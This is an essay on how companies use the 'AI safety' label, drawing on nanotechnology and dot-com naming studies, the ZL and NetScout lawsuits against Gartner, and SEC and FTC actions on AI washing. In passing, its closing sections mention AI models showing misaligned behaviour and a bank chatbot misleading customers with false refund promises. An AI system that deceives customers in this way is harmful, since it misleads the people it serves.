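In *Hedging Your Bets* (2013), Nina Granqvist, Stine Grodal and Jennifer Woolley examined why executives did or did not call their companies nanotechnology companies. They interviewed executives and found that some claimed the label, some distanced themselves from it, and others hedged by using it only with some audiences or in some contexts. The companies whose executives claimed the label varied widely in their real nanotechnology capability.

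Interviews are a good way to learn why executives chose a label, but the executives may have made their choices sound more deliberate than they were. The study also doesn't show how much money the label brought in. Large government programmes supported nanotechnology, so executives had a reason to use the label even if customers didn't care about it.

AI safety grants are small compared with private investment in AI, so government funding is probably a weaker motive there. Hedging seems more likely to carry over, since Alice combines several labels and Juniper Ventures varies its label with its audience. A company's choice of label is therefore better evidence of its audience than of its technology, though neither practice is evidence of weak capability.

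### Dot-com names and share prices

Michael Cooper, Orlin Dimitrov and Raghavendra Rau measured the financial effect of a label in *A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (2001). They studied 95 companies that took internet-related names in 1998 and 1999, and calculated their abnormal returns, meaning the part of a share's gain that general market movements don't explain:

abnormal return = actual return − expected return

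If a share rises 10% on a day when its benchmark predicts a 2% rise, its abnormal return is 8%. The companies' abnormal returns over the ten days around the announcement added up to about 74% on average.

The gain was similar for companies that did most of their business online and companies that did hardly any. If investors had been responding to new information about the business, the mostly online companies should have gained more. Cooper and colleagues found no sign that the gain faded soon afterwards.

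The size of the effect depended on when companies changed their names. Rau and other colleagues found that after internet shares collapsed, companies gained value by removing "dotcom" from their names. The companies in the original sample were also listed, so anyone could buy their shares, whereas most AI safety start-ups raise money from a few professional investors who can question the founders and inspect the product. A start-up that adds "safety" to its name is therefore unlikely to gain close to 74%. But the finding is a warning for fields where investors can't easily check the technology. Safe Superintelligence raised billions of dollars without a product, although its founders' reputations probably mattered far more than its name.

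### ZL Technologies v. Gartner

Vendors have twice taken Gartner to court over a Magic Quadrant. ZL Technologies, which sold software for storing and searching companies' email, sued in 2009. Gartner had rated ZL a Niche Player and its much larger competitor Symantec a Leader every year since 2005. ZL alleged that its software searched faster and more accurately than Symantec's, and that Gartner had not tested either product. It also alleged that the US Department of Veterans Affairs had made a $16 million purchase from another supplier entirely because of a Magic Quadrant.

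ZL's complaint about paying clients was more about access than bribery. In *ZL Technologies, Inc. v. Gartner, Inc* (2010), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California summarises ZL's claim that vendors paid $25,000 or more a year for a basic subscription that gave them time with analysts. According to ZL, these vendors could learn what an analyst thought and adjust their presentations, while vendors that didn't pay could give a briefing but got no reaction. ZL also said Gartner had a financial interest in favouring its customers, though ZL had itself paid for analysts' time.

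The court dismissed the case because it considered the rating an opinion, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects. Gartner had used facts, but how it weighted them was a judgement that nobody could prove true or false. Gartner's claims to be objective did not change this. *ZL Technologies, Inc. v. Gartner, Inc.* (2009), an earlier ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, had called such claims "puffery", the legal term for praise too vague to be a statement of fact.

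On appeal, the Ninth Circuit agreed in *ZL Technologies, Inc. v. Gartner Group, Inc* (2011), noting that only one of the 15 criteria directly concerned the product and that nothing indicated that Gartner had tested it. This helped Gartner in court, but it is also a reason to doubt that a high rating shows that a product prevents harm.

Because the case ended before either side had to produce evidence, the courts never decided whether payment affected the ratings or whether ZL's software was better. The district court said only that an economic bias would not remove the legal protection for an opinion.

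### NetScout v. Gartner

NetScout, which sells network monitoring tools, accused Gartner more directly. It alleged in its complaint that Gartner had a "pay-to-play" business model and ranked clients higher if they spent a lot on its services, according to Nicastro's *Vendor Sues Gartner Over Magic Quadrant 'Pay to Play' Model*. A judge refused to dismiss the case in December 2015, as NetScout announced in *Rejects Gartner's Attempt to Dismiss Case* (2015), so this time Gartner's internal emails became public.

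On 2 December 2013, a draft Gartner chart placed NetScout among the Leaders. The next day, NetScout declined to take part in a paid advisory day. By 4 December it was on the line between Leaders and Challengers. On 5 December the lead analyst wrote that he had "tweaked some of the weightings to give us better control", which moved NetScout further into the Challengers quadrant. NetScout was still among the Challengers when Gartner published the report in March 2014.

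The Connecticut Supreme Court's January 2020 decision in *NetScout Systems, Inc. v. Gartner, Inc.* gives reasons to doubt that the refusal caused the change. Almost all the vendors' positions worsened as the analysts revised the chart, and NetScout's position relative to the others stayed about the same. None of the emails linked the revisions to spending. The court ruled for Gartner because the ratings and the criticisms of NetScout were opinions and NetScout had too little evidence of a pay-to-play scheme.

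The court held that NetScout had not produced enough evidence to take its accusation to a jury. It did not find that payment has no effect, although Gartner (2020) announced that the case had "affirmed the independence and objectivity of our research". The court also left open whether someone in a different position with a different legal claim, such as a customer who relied on a rating and bought a bad product, might succeed.

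According to the ruling, more than 4,000 Gartner subscribers viewed the report, while the online reprints that vendors had bought drew about 18,700 views. Vendors who liked their positions therefore did much of the distribution, as they did after the AI governance chart of 2026.

### Whether paying clients get better ratings

There seems to be no published statistical study of whether Gartner rates paying clients higher than similar vendors that don't pay. The closest is an analysis by NetScout's expert witness, who found a correlation between spending and ratings only after leaving out the two vendors that had spent the most. Gartner had rated both of them about the same as NetScout or lower. The court reasonably rejected the analysis, but one chart of a few vendors could not have settled the question either way. The trial judge also barred NetScout from getting evidence on Gartner's dealings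 with other companies, and NetScout did not challenge that decision on appeal.

Even a large correlation between Gartner subscriptions and ratings would be hard to interpret, because successful vendors have more money for subscriptions and may also deserve better ratings. A good study would follow the same vendors over many years and check whether their ratings rose after they became clients, compared with similar vendors that never became clients. It would need Gartner's private sales records and, ideally, an independent measure of product quality.

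Accounts of Gartner's incentives differ. DiPerna (2019), in *What does it cost to be included in Gartner research?*, repeated Gartner's denial that clients get better positions. In Securosis' *The Gartner Tax and Magic Quadrants*, a former Gartner employee agrees that vendors cannot buy a rating directly, though he thinks money can influence the process. He also writes that analysts' pay does not depend on what vendors spend. This partly conflicts with the Connecticut court's account of the evidence, which the court had to read in NetScout's favour. In that account, Gartner judged analysts partly on the revenue they generated, including sales of advisory services to vendors.

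Better access for clients is less controversial. According to IIAR's *Do you need to pay Gartner to be in the Magic Quadrant* (2016), a vendor that isn't a client can brief an analyst perhaps four times a year and should get no feedback, whereas a client can talk to its analysts every week or so. This could improve ratings without dishonesty, since half of the chart measures vision and Gartner favours vendors whose view of the market matches its own. CMSWire's *How Vendors Learn to Play the Gartner Game* reports that ZL later rose to Visionary in December 2011, seven months after losing its appeal, and to Leader in late 2013. This suggests that Gartner did not hold the lawsuit against ZL, but it doesn't show whether the cause of the rise was better software or better presentation.

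The advantage of access to analysts probably carries over to AI, and may be larger in a category whose definition is still changing. A start-up that works on misalignment could learn from an analyst that buyers ask mostly about data leaks, and rewrite its presentation to focus on them. Its rating might improve even if the product stayed the same.

### When a label becomes a false statement

ZL and NetScout lost largely because nobody can prove an opinion false. US regulators have been more successful against companies that made specific false claims about AI, a practice known as AI washing. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) announced settlements with two investment advisers. Delphia had said it used machine learning on its clients' data to choose investments, but the SEC found that it didn't have that capability. Global Predictions had called itself the first regulated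 AI financial adviser and could not support the claim. The two firms paid a combined $400,000 without admitting or denying the findings.

Later cases also depended on facts that investigators could check. In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation had misled investors about software that took orders at drive-through restaurants. The company had claimed that the software eliminated the need for human order-takers, but most orders still needed human help. That April the SEC and federal prosecutors accused the founder of Nate, a private start-up, of raising more than $40 million by saying that its shopping app used AI when workers overseas were completing the purchases by hand.

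In all of these cases, the question was whether the AI existed and did the job described. Safety is harder to check because it concerns harm that does not happen. The closest precedent is a December 2024 case brought by another regulator, the Federal Trade Commission, which acts against deceptive advertising. The commission alleged that IntelliVision lacked the evidence to support its claim that its facial recognition software had no racial or gender bias. A regulator could therefore challenge a safety claim without proving that anyone had been harmed, if the claim was specific enough to need evidence.

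The hypothetical claims below range from vague to specific.

| Claim | How someone could show that it was false |
|---|---|
| "We are a leader in AI safety" | Probably nobody could, since it is an opinion |
| "Safety is our mission" | Find evidence that the managers did not mean it |
| "Our models are aligned" | Find serious misaligned behaviour, though good test results would not prove the claim true |
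| "Outside experts test every model before release" | Compare the release dates with the experts' records |
| "Our filter blocks 95% of requests for help with fraud" | Repeat the test on a fair sample of requests |

The label "AI safety" will rarely be false on its own, because the broad definition of the term covers so many products. A regulator acting against safetywashing that contains no false statement would have to show that the whole presentation was misleading. For example, a company that sells hate speech filters might have let investors believe it had a method for detecting deception.

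Now that Anthropic is a listed company, its statements about safety can affect its share price. The SEC could much more easily check whether Anthropic searched as many transcripts as it reported than whether its models are aligned. A rule that punishes only specific claims that are false might encourage companies to be vague. Anthropic's detailed risk reports give a regulator far more to check than Safe Superintelligence's short statements.

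The SEC's powers also mainly protect investors. If a bank buys a filter described as AI safety and its chatbot still misleads a customer, the customer may never have seen the vendor's claim. The bank is in a better position because, before it signs, it can ask the vendor to put a number in the contract, such as the share of false refund promises the filter will catch on a test the bank designs. If the filter falls short, the bank can hold the vendor to that number without arguing about what "safety" means.
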